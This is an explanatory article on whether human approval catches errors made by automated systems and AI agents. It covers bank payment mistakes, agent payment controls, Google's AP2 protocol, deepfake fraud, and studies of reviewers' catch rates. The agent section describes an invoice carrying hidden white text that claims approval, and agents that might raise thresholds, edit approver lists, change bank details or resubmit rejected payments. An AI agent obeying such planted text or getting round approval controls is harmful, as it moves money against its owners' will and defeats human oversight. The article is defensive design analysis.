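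Nobody else stepped in during those 14 minutes. It was a public holiday, and the team that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts and escalated none of them. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

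#### The $81 trillion credit

The largest of the three mistakes cost nothing. In March 2024, a sanctions filter stopped four payments totalling $280 to a Citigroup customer's account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so in April the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but did not, and Citigroup credited the customer with $81 trillion, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025).

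A second official, who had to check the entry before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. Gandel and Franklin do not describe that official's screen, but comparing the amount with the original four payments would have exposed the mistake. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after posting, and the bank reversed the entry a few hours later.

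The checker saw the maker's entry, but the third employee caught the error by looking at its effect on the balances, where $81 trillion is hard to overlook at a bank with assets well under $3 trillion. Citigroup told Estrada (*Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, 2025) that it could not have executed a payment of this size, and that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is plausible, since no money left, but this case never tested those controls.

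Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses of this size were unusual at American banks, but banks do not have to report them, so there are no public figures for comparison.

### When an AI agent prepares the payment

Citigroup reasonably responded to the $81 trillion error by automating more. Software that copied the $280 from the original payments would have avoided the problem with the 15 zeros. An AI agent can also match an invoice to a purchase order without getting bored, and would probably make fewer typing mistakes than a clerk. But using an agent changes the checker's job in at least four ways.

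An AI agent can prepare more payments than an approver has time to review carefully. If a clerk prepares 60 payments a day and the approver spends five minutes on each, the review takes five hours. If an agent prepares 600, reviewing them at the same pace would take 50 hours. An approver who has to finish them in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each.

An agent's speed matters most after a payment is rejected. A clerk will usually ask why, whereas an agent can correct the paperwork and resubmit within seconds, perhaps to a different approver. If each approver independently catches 60% of wrong payments, a wrong payment submitted to three approvers has a 78% chance of being approved by at least one. The payment system should therefore link a new attempt to the earlier rejection and send it to the approver who rejected the payment.

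PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) points out that an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments under one identity merges controls that companies have kept apart for decades. Companies seldom plan this. They give the agent access to email, then to the supplier file so it can fill in missing details, and then to the bank to cover for someone on holiday.

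Giving the work to two agents with separate logins helps only partly. If both run on the same model and read the same mailbox, one forged email can deceive both. In Sánchez's tests, models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, which suggests that even models from different companies would not be fully independent. Two such agents could check each other's work and still share the same wrong belief, as the Revlon approvers did.

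The fourth change is that forged supporting documents are harder to spot. Clerks used to catch some forgeries because the logo was blurred or the wording was odd. A thief with a language model can now produce a well-written invoice, contract and delivery note that agree with one another. The company's own agent may add to the problem if it misreads the delivery note and gives the approver a confident but mistaken summary, such as "matches the purchase order, goods received, price within 2%".

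An approver should check at least one fact against a record that neither the agent nor the sender of the invoice could have written, such as the warehouse's log of what arrived or the bank details the company used last year. If the account is new, the approver should make a call-back to the supplier.

### Putting the hold in the payment system

A company could try to create a checkpoint by telling its agent never to pay more than €10,000 without approval. The agent will usually follow this instruction, but the model processes it as text along with everything else it reads, including emails from strangers. An invoice might contain a sentence in white type saying that the finance director has already approved it. The agent might also mistake a friendly reply from the finance director for approval, or decide that the rule doesn't cover a payment in dollars.

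The hold is much safer when the payment system's permissions enforce it. The agent's login only lets it create payments with the status "pending". Only a person's login can change the status to "released", and the system refuses if that person also prepared the payment. Even an agent completely deceived by the white text could therefore create a pending payment but not release it.

Soft and hard blocks differ in the same way. The London trader could dismiss the soft warnings by deciding they did not matter, but could not remove the hard blocks.

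Permissions also fail if the agent can bypass them. An agent that cannot release payments may still be able to raise the threshold, edit the list of approvers, or change a supplier's bank details after the approval. It may also have access to the approver's mailbox, where the approval links arrive. The system should tie each approval to the exact amount and account that the approver saw, and cancel the approval if either changes. It should also require something from the approver that the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. A company can test these controls with little effort by logging in as the agent and trying to release a payment.

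The company shouldn't depend on the instruction, but it is still worth keeping because an agent given the rule will waste less of everyone's time on payments the system would refuse.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google has built similar ideas into the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common standard for agents that shop on people's behalf, which it announced in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. The alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, along with two working groups to develop the standards further, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

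Wherever an agent takes part, AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats it as "a potential attacker" and requires every check to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The user approves purchases on what AP2 calls a *trusted surface*, a screen that must not involve a language model.

The user signs *mandates* there, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate for the goods goes to the shop, and the payment mandate for the money goes to the companies that handle the payment. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that each can be *open*, containing only the user's conditions, or *closed*, authorising a specific amount for a specific purchase.

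#### With the person present

Suppose an agent finds a pair of trainers for $199. The purchase then goes through these steps.

1. The shop signs a digital description of the cart, which commits it to the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the details to the trusted surface, which displays them to the user.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates.
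4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a one-off payment credential.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed, and then takes the payment.

Both mandates contain a *hash* of the signed cart, a short code computed from its contents. If the agent swaps the trainers for a $900 watch after the user approves the cart, the new cart produces a different hash and the shop must refuse the sale. In maker-checker terms, the agent is the maker and the user is the checker.

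#### With the person absent

Version 0.2 added purchases without the user present, according to the FIDO Alliance. The user signs open mandates in advance. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its own digital key. The shop and the payment companies check that the open mandates name that key and that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions a user can set in advance on an agent's payments, including an amount range for each payment, a total budget, permitted recipients and cards, dates, and how often the agent may pay. The specification recommends letting the mandate expire as soon as the agent could have finished the task. If the shop is unsure that a purchase meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.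 However, a shop that wants the sale has little reason to request this approval.

#### Weak points

The documentation is inconsistent about units, which could lead to the kind of mistake the London trader made. It defines the limits for a single payment as whole numbers of cents, so that 20000 means $200, but its example gives them as 100.50 and 10.00. The example for the total budget is 1000.00, and the budget's definition doesn't specify a unit. A developer who confused dollars with cents could set a limit a hundred times too high without making any signature invalid.

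AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles. The company that supplies the agent may run the trusted surface too, and in one version of the scheme it signs on the user's behalf with its own key. The company behind the maker (the agent) then signs the approval that should come from the checker (the user), and the signature shows only that the company said the user had agreed.

One protection against paying twice is a rule that the agent must not present a second open mandate until the first has failed. Relying on the agent to follow this rule seems inconsistent with a design that treats it as an attacker. The payment companies should keep their own count, which they must do anyway to enforce a total budget.

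*Agent Governance Protocol*, an alternative to AP2 from the banking standards body BIAN, objects that AP2 has no quick way to cut off a compromised agent and keeps no record of the policy behind a payment or of who approved it. The criticism uses names from an earlier version of AP2. Version 0.2 partly meets the second objection because its signed mandates and receipts record what the user agreed to, but they would not show which company rule allowed an employee to agree to it. An expiry date is also a poor substitute for a way to cut off an agent quickly.

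### What advance consent cannot replace

A person who signs an open mandate approves a rule, and nobody reviews the resulting purchase before it goes through. This is often reasonable. For example, someone who wants to buy trainers when the price drops below $100 gains little from being woken up to confirm the purchase.

The signed conditions limit how much the user can lose, but not how likely the agent is to go wrong. With a monthly budget of $1,000, the user could lose at most about $1,000 to unwanted purchases. For many small payments, that limit may protect the user better than a tired approver would. A single payment of €480,000 requires a budget of at least that much, so the user could lose the full amount.

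Advance consent also covers only what the user could foresee and the software can check. AP2's documentation gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to enforce. But AP2 defines no condition for being near the stage, so unless the mandate lists the acceptable tickets one by one, the user has to trust the agent's idea of near. (Developers can add new types of condition, though somebody would still have to define "near".)

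In a company, the unforeseen facts are usually about the other party to the transaction. Suppose a finance director signs a mandate in January for payments to a named supplier, up to €500,000 a month. In March, the supplier becomes insolvent, or a thief takes over its email account and sends new bank details. The payments still meet every condition in the mandate. An approver who looked at the March invoice might notice the problem.

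AP2 is not currently designed for such payments. According to its documentation, the first version supports cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers will come later. But a company could build the same kind of advance consent into its own payment system, and many standing payment orders already work this way. Advance consent makes sense for rent, which is the same every month, but not for payments a company would otherwise hold because they are large or unfamiliar.

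### The approver who was deceived

Permissions can ensure that a genuine employee approves a payment, but not that the employee knows who is asking for it. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to thieves.

Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The employee received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud until a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded right. The thieves had used AI and recordings of the real people to fabricate everyone else on the call. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

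The employee was sensible to be suspicious of the message and to want to see the person behind it, and a few years earlier that would probably have been enough. The mistake was accepting evidence through a channel the thieves had set up. If the employee had hung up and called the finance chief on the number in the company directory, the fake would have failed, however good it looked.

The transfers averaged about $1.7 million each. A cumulative limit would have added up the payments to each account, and a delay on payments to new accounts might have left time for the call to head office. Neither control depends on anyone recognising a deepfake, so both are a better investment than training staff to look for strange blinking.

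The fraud would be harder to stop if an AI agent had prepared the transfers. The agent might read the forged message, find the supposed project in the files and assemble supporting papers, so the approver would get the same false story from both the message and the agent. A call-back would still work if a person or a separate system made the call. If the agent made the call and reported the result, the approver would again depend on the agent.

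### Regulators and banks

Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. The report's listed risks include agents that act without human validation and approval, and agents that exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to restrict what agents can do, and how to track their actions and decisions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover agents and include human oversight among the controls it expects.

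Both regulators let the firm set the amount above which a person must approve a transaction, as Singapore's general framework for agents does. This is sensible, since a $1 million trade is routine at one broker and could ruin another. But it also lets a firm satisfy the regulators' wording with an approval step that doesn't work.

The Citigroup fine suggests what might happen to such a firm afterwards. The FCA did not accept two warnings that a trader had clicked through as adequate protection. The breaches it listed included the failure to reconsider a pop-up that traders could dismiss without reading, the lack of a hard block, and a limit that was too high to be effective. The FCA applied general duties of skill, care and control, which would also cover an order from an AI agent. After this fine, a bank that let an approver release an agent's trades from a list of 711 warnings could hardly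 claim to be unaware of the problem.

Banks publish little about the exact limits they set. BNY is a large American bank that holds and transfers assets for investors. Its AI agent can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer, pull the records and draft a reply, but a manager reviews the draft before it is sent. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) takes this account from a Microsoft case study, and also reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. That figure doesn't measure how often managers corrected drafts. The managers are also reviewing a message about a payment, which is easier to correct than the payment itself.

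BNY also gives its AI workers their own company logins and assigns each to a particular team, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025. This addresses the problem of one identity holding several roles. It also means that a person's actions and an agent's can be told apart in the log, which isn't possible if the agent uses an employee's login.

*Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to settle how far they will delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene. Tim Joslyn, the technology chief of the payment software company Paymentology, recommends deciding how far to delegate by first running the agent in *shadow mode*, in which it records what it would have done while employees make the real decisions (PYMNTS, *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*). The company using the agent then compares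 the two sets of decisions, gives the agent permission for particular actions, amounts and counterparties, and extends that permission as results come in.

Joslyn sells such systems, but the method is sound within limits, because a company learns about the agent's errors before they affect real payments. It works best for small payments. If an agent makes no mistakes in 10,000 shadow decisions, its true error rate is very probably below 0.03%. A company that makes only 200 payments a year above €1 million would need a year to test the agent on 200 decisions. Even if the agent got them all right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean three wrong decisions a year on payments of that size.

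## What reviewers do with AI recommendations

In three experiments published between August and November 2026, people checking car prices, medical answers and computer code caught between 34% and 39% of the AI system's errors, compared with the 50% or 60% assumed in the earlier examples. Employers and banks rarely publish how often their own reviewers are right, so most of the evidence about dismissals and payments has to come from similar tasks.

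### How many errors people catch

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or valued used cars before, but none did so for a living. For each of 16 listings, they saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers chose the listings so that the model's verdict matched that of a panel of car experts exactly three-quarters of the time.

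Participants overrode 39% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 28% of its right ones. Because right verdicts were three times as common, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants' final answers were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what else the screen showed, whereas accepting every verdict would have scored 75%. At these override rates, overriding makes decisions more accurate only if the AI is wrong more than about 42% of the time.

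Some participants also saw a short explanation of each verdict. This raised their acceptance of correct verdicts from 70% to 75% but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong ones. Others saw the overall verdict alongside two separate ones, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. With this display, the catch rate fell from 42% to 36%. People found the AI more convincing when its separate verdicts agreed, although the researchers had made agreement unrelated to accuracy. The participants' instinct was reasonable, because agreement between sources is often a good sign in real life, but it can also falsely reassure a payment approver when one forger produced all the documents.

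*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an AI assistant's answers. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers with their sources and could change their own. Only one did worse with the assistant than without it. The assistant ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that newer models have since overtaken.

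According to the counts in the paper, the assistant alone would have scored about 87.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%).

The sources made a large difference when a doctor's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the cited sources supported the assistant kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a doctor who already found the assistant persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, a company that asks its AI agent to attach evidence to every proposed payment should not assume the evidence will make a wrong proposal easier to reject.

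*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills used an AI agent to write short pieces of code and reviewed the results. In a third of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A reviewer's assurance is therefore poor evidence that a file is free of errors.

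The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed. People spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and less than six on the others, although part of that gap is the time it took to fix the defect.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs rejected | AI alone | People with AI |
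|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 people with used-car experience | 39% | 28% | 75% right | 62% to 67% right |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors | 34% | 10% | 87.5% right | 82.6% right |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 39% | Not reported | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The three catch rates are probably close together by chance. The programmers caught 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different average. An employer can't apply the table's 39% to its own reviewers, but it can conclude that any claim of a 60% catch rate needs evidence.

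### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

A reviewer can sometimes see from a single listing that the AI has the price wrong. Discrimination is harder to spot because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington studied this in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 528 people in the United States online, most of whom were not experienced recruiters. Participants read five CVs for a job and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which let the researchers exclude participants who weren't paying attention. The AI recommendations were simulated and favoured one group to varying degrees.

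People chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, people favoured that group about 90% of the time. The researchers also tested a milder bias modelled on real language models. With this bias, the AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs in 74% of cases on average, and participants did so in 75%.

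The 90% figure doesn't mean that people accepted 90% of bad recommendations, because the four main candidates were equally good and no single shortlist was a mistake. Participants lost nothing by following the AI. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once, which is too little to notice a pattern. An HR manager who approves one dismissal at a time is in much the same position. She may find a decent reason in every file and never learn that the software recommends dismissing older workers twice as often as younger ones with the same record.

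*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers or had decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

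About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had. Both models were random forests, a much older and simpler technique than today's language models.

The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory model equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

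Yet this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair model favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also biased choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, says that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

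The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how much people follow AI. This may be partly because the professionals had money at stake and had stated their own preferences before they started, whereas the Washington participants were choosing among equally good options and had little reason to resist a suggestion. Neither group filtered out the AI's bias. The professionals passed on its discrimination even though they followed it too little to benefit from its accuracy.

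### When the AI is better than the reviewer

The doctors with an assistant did better than doctors alone but worse than the assistant alone, which is a common result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does at a checkpoint.

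On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. That loss was small, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.23. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

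One group of researchers in the analysis had used the same set-up for different tasks, and the accuracy figures show both results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. For example, someone who can recognise a warbler will notice when the AI misidentifies one, but people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones can't judge whether the AI's advice is good.

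The same team has since built a self-updating version, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) included 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results also vary enormously between experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The collection excludes work that hasn't been peer reviewed, so it tends to lag behind the newest models.

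**As AI improves, more decisions will resemble the fake hotel reviews.** A reviewer who is less accurate than the system will tend to make its decisions worse. Even a very good reviewer will have less to add. If the software is right 99.5% of the time, perfect review can raise accuracy by only half a percentage point, while wrongly overriding 1% of its correct recommendations would lower it by almost a full point. Review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile, as in the earlier dismissal example, if the errors it prevents do much more harm than the ones it adds.

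Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where the overseer finds and overrides bad outputs, from synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, and a checkpoint can be worthwhile without it. A checkpoint can also achieve more than the experiments suggest if the reviewer knows something the system does not. Participants in such experiments usually see much the same information as the AI, whereas an approver can telephone the supplier and a manager can ask the packer about her scanner, though this helps only if they actually do so.

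### Overrides in real offices

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for either having no data or relying on artificial checking tasks. A few studies do follow people in their normal jobs, but the AI in them is older and simpler.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, software calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong inputs for some families, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

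The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had no warning of the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. The score did not use the caller's allegation. A manager with access to dispatch records would have a similar advantage over software that uses only the scan log.

The study shows that the workers noticed something was wrong, but not that they caught most of the errors or that children were safer as a result. A later study of the same county, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), found that workers also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases went to an investigator was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if they had always followed the algorithm. This is the opposite of what happened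 in the Washington hiring experiment. The workers attributed the smaller gap to looking at the whole situation and adjusting for things they knew the algorithm missed.

Bail judges in the United States did much worse. In many places, an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' decisions in one jurisdiction with the results the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between judges who receive similar cases.

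Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events.

The bail judges were experienced professionals with full authority to disagree, which is roughly what the law asks of a reviewer, yet most of their overrides were not useful. An organisation also can't learn much about a particular reviewer from the average, since only one judge in ten added something valuable. An employer with 20 managers who review dismissals could have two whose overrides are excellent, but it would have to check the managers' decisions to find out which two.

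Reviewers can also drift away from the algorithm over time. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score, which they could always override and often did. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges released slightly more defendants at first, then gradually went back to making mostly the same decisions as before.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers a rare comparison of error rates with and without human involvement. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to look for fraud in benefit claims. Until 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding by itself. The agency then demanded that people repay the benefits, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

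The state later went back over its findings. Charette (2018), writing in IEEE Spectrum, reports these results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings in which a person took part were wrong 44% of the time, about half the error rate of findings made without one. But nearly 10,000 of them were still wrong, and an employer would not normally keep a fraud investigator with that error rate.

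Human review may not explain the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and the kind of case may have determined whether an employee became involved. For example, the system could treat someone as guilty for failing to answer an online questionnaire within ten days, and many innocent people never saw the questionnaire. If claimants who did answer were more likely to reach an employee, the two groups differed before any review.

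The share of errors the employees caught depends on how many of the accusations that reached them were wrong. For simplicity, these calculations assume that the employees never rejected a correct accusation. If 85% of the accusations were wrong, the same share as in the other group, the employees must have caught 86% of the errors to bring that share down to 44%, which would be an outstanding performance. If 60% were wrong, they caught 48% of the errors, and if 44% were wrong, they caught none. The published figures are compatible with all three cases.

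"Some human involvement" is also vague, since it could mean a full investigation or an employee who handled one step and never questioned the result. The state itself decided which findings were wrong, and it may have judged cases more leniently after the scandal than at the time. The safest conclusion from the first row of the table is that even a mediocre reviewer who read a sample of the software's accusations should have noticed the errors. The software was wrong 85% of the time and produced tens of thousands of accusations before anyone stopped it.

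### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias, the usual explanation, includes two kinds of error. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

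In a payment department, errors of omission may be more common than errors of commission, though the latter get most of the attention. If software highlights suspicious invoices, the approver will look hard at those and pass over the rest. Similarly, the programmers who missed hidden defects treated a passed check as proof that the code worked.

A score can also mislead a reviewer who intends to form an independent opinion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, though everyone knew the number was irrelevant. A reviewer who opens a driver's file and sees "fraud probability 91%" has much more reason to take the number seriously,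 and may adjust too little even after finding a good explanation for the trips.

The Washington hiring experiment suggests that scepticism is not enough to protect reviewers from an AI's influence. When the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor still shifted their choices a long way towards what it recommended.

#### Errors that are too rare

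Good software creates a further problem because its mistakes are rare, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

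Some of those misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that volunteers had got into a rhythm of pressing "no" and sometimes realised their mistake too late. But Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. People reviewing invoices probably also stop looking sooner when there is usually nothing to find, though the exact percentages won't carry over because reading an invoice is different from searching an image.

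This is a reason to think the 2026 experiments overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in practice. The AI was wrong in 25% of the car listings and about 12% of the medical answers, and a third of the programming tasks had hidden defects. In the payment example, the software is wrong once in 200 proposals. Real approvers have some advantages over volunteers, such as training and a job to lose, but they also spend most of their day approving payments that are fine.

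Vigilance can fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only 18 people contributed to this comparison, and the tasks were not identical, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop is consistent with what one regular AI user told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

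#### No news about mistakes

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that every uneventful approval increases the reviewer's trust, and that serious failures may be too rare to bring it back down. The paper presents no new data, but an experiment published in November 2026 supports part of its argument.

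Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer and had been either always right or always wrong in the preceding conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, participants did not know which kind of assistant they had, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

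The questions were hard enough that most people could not have used their own knowledge to judge how often the assistant was right. A specialist reviewing familiar cases would probably do better. Even so, the experiment points to an important difference between payments and dismissals, which is how likely reviewers are to learn of their mistakes. If an approver sends money to the wrong account, the real supplier complains within weeks, but if a manager approves the dismissal of a packer whose scanner was faulty, the packer leaves and the manager will probably never find out about the fault. Reviewers of dismissals could therefore use a bad system for years without learning to distrust it.

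Halfway through the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, the programmers saw how their code had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before that and 51% afterwards, though practice may account for some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so they seem to have become better at checking but not at knowing when they had failed.

#### Too little time, and the risk of disagreeing

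These experiments provide little evidence on whether workload causes rubber-stamping, though it is the most obvious explanation. The Washington researchers allowed four minutes for five CVs because they thought real recruiters were about that rushed. They did not test a longer limit, so nobody knows whether more time would have reduced the bias. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 people said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant. That is believable, but it is a small sample of people describing their own habits. An approver with 48 seconds per payment will not phone many suppliers. It is less clear whether an approver with five minutes would, because the programmers had no time limit and still missed most of the hidden defects.

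Disagreeing with the software can also be risky for the reviewer. An approver who wrongly overrides a fraud warning has personally allowed a fraudulent payment. If they follow a warning that turns out to be false, they annoy a supplier but can point out that the system recommended it. They also have a reason to agree when the software recommends paying, because they would have to explain the delay if they blocked a genuine payment.

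There is little evidence on how often such fears decide the outcome. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This is closer to loyalty than to fear, but it would have the same effect on a manager whose company has announced that it trusts the new system. They also asked for clearer guidance on when they should override the AI.

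The call workers in Allegheny County had to ask a supervisor before overriding some of the highest scores, but they still overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. They had heard the caller's account, so they could give the supervisor a specific reason. A manager who has only the software's score and a vague feeling that something is off will find it much harder to justify an override.

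## Designing a review that can change the outcome

A reviewer who wants to overturn a recommendation needs a specific reason. Whether they can find one depends largely on the organisation's earlier choices, such as which records they can open and how many minutes they have for each case.

### A worker with a broken scanner

Suppose a warehouse uses the thresholds from Amazon's Staten Island guidelines, under which a worker is dismissed for being idle for two hours in a day. The software adds up every gap of five minutes or more between a worker's scans, leaving out breaks and meetings. One day it finds four gaps that together reach the threshold for a picker, who collects ordered goods from the shelves, and it recommends dismissing her.

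| Gap in her scans | Minutes | Equipment log | Boxes the conveyor carried from her aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
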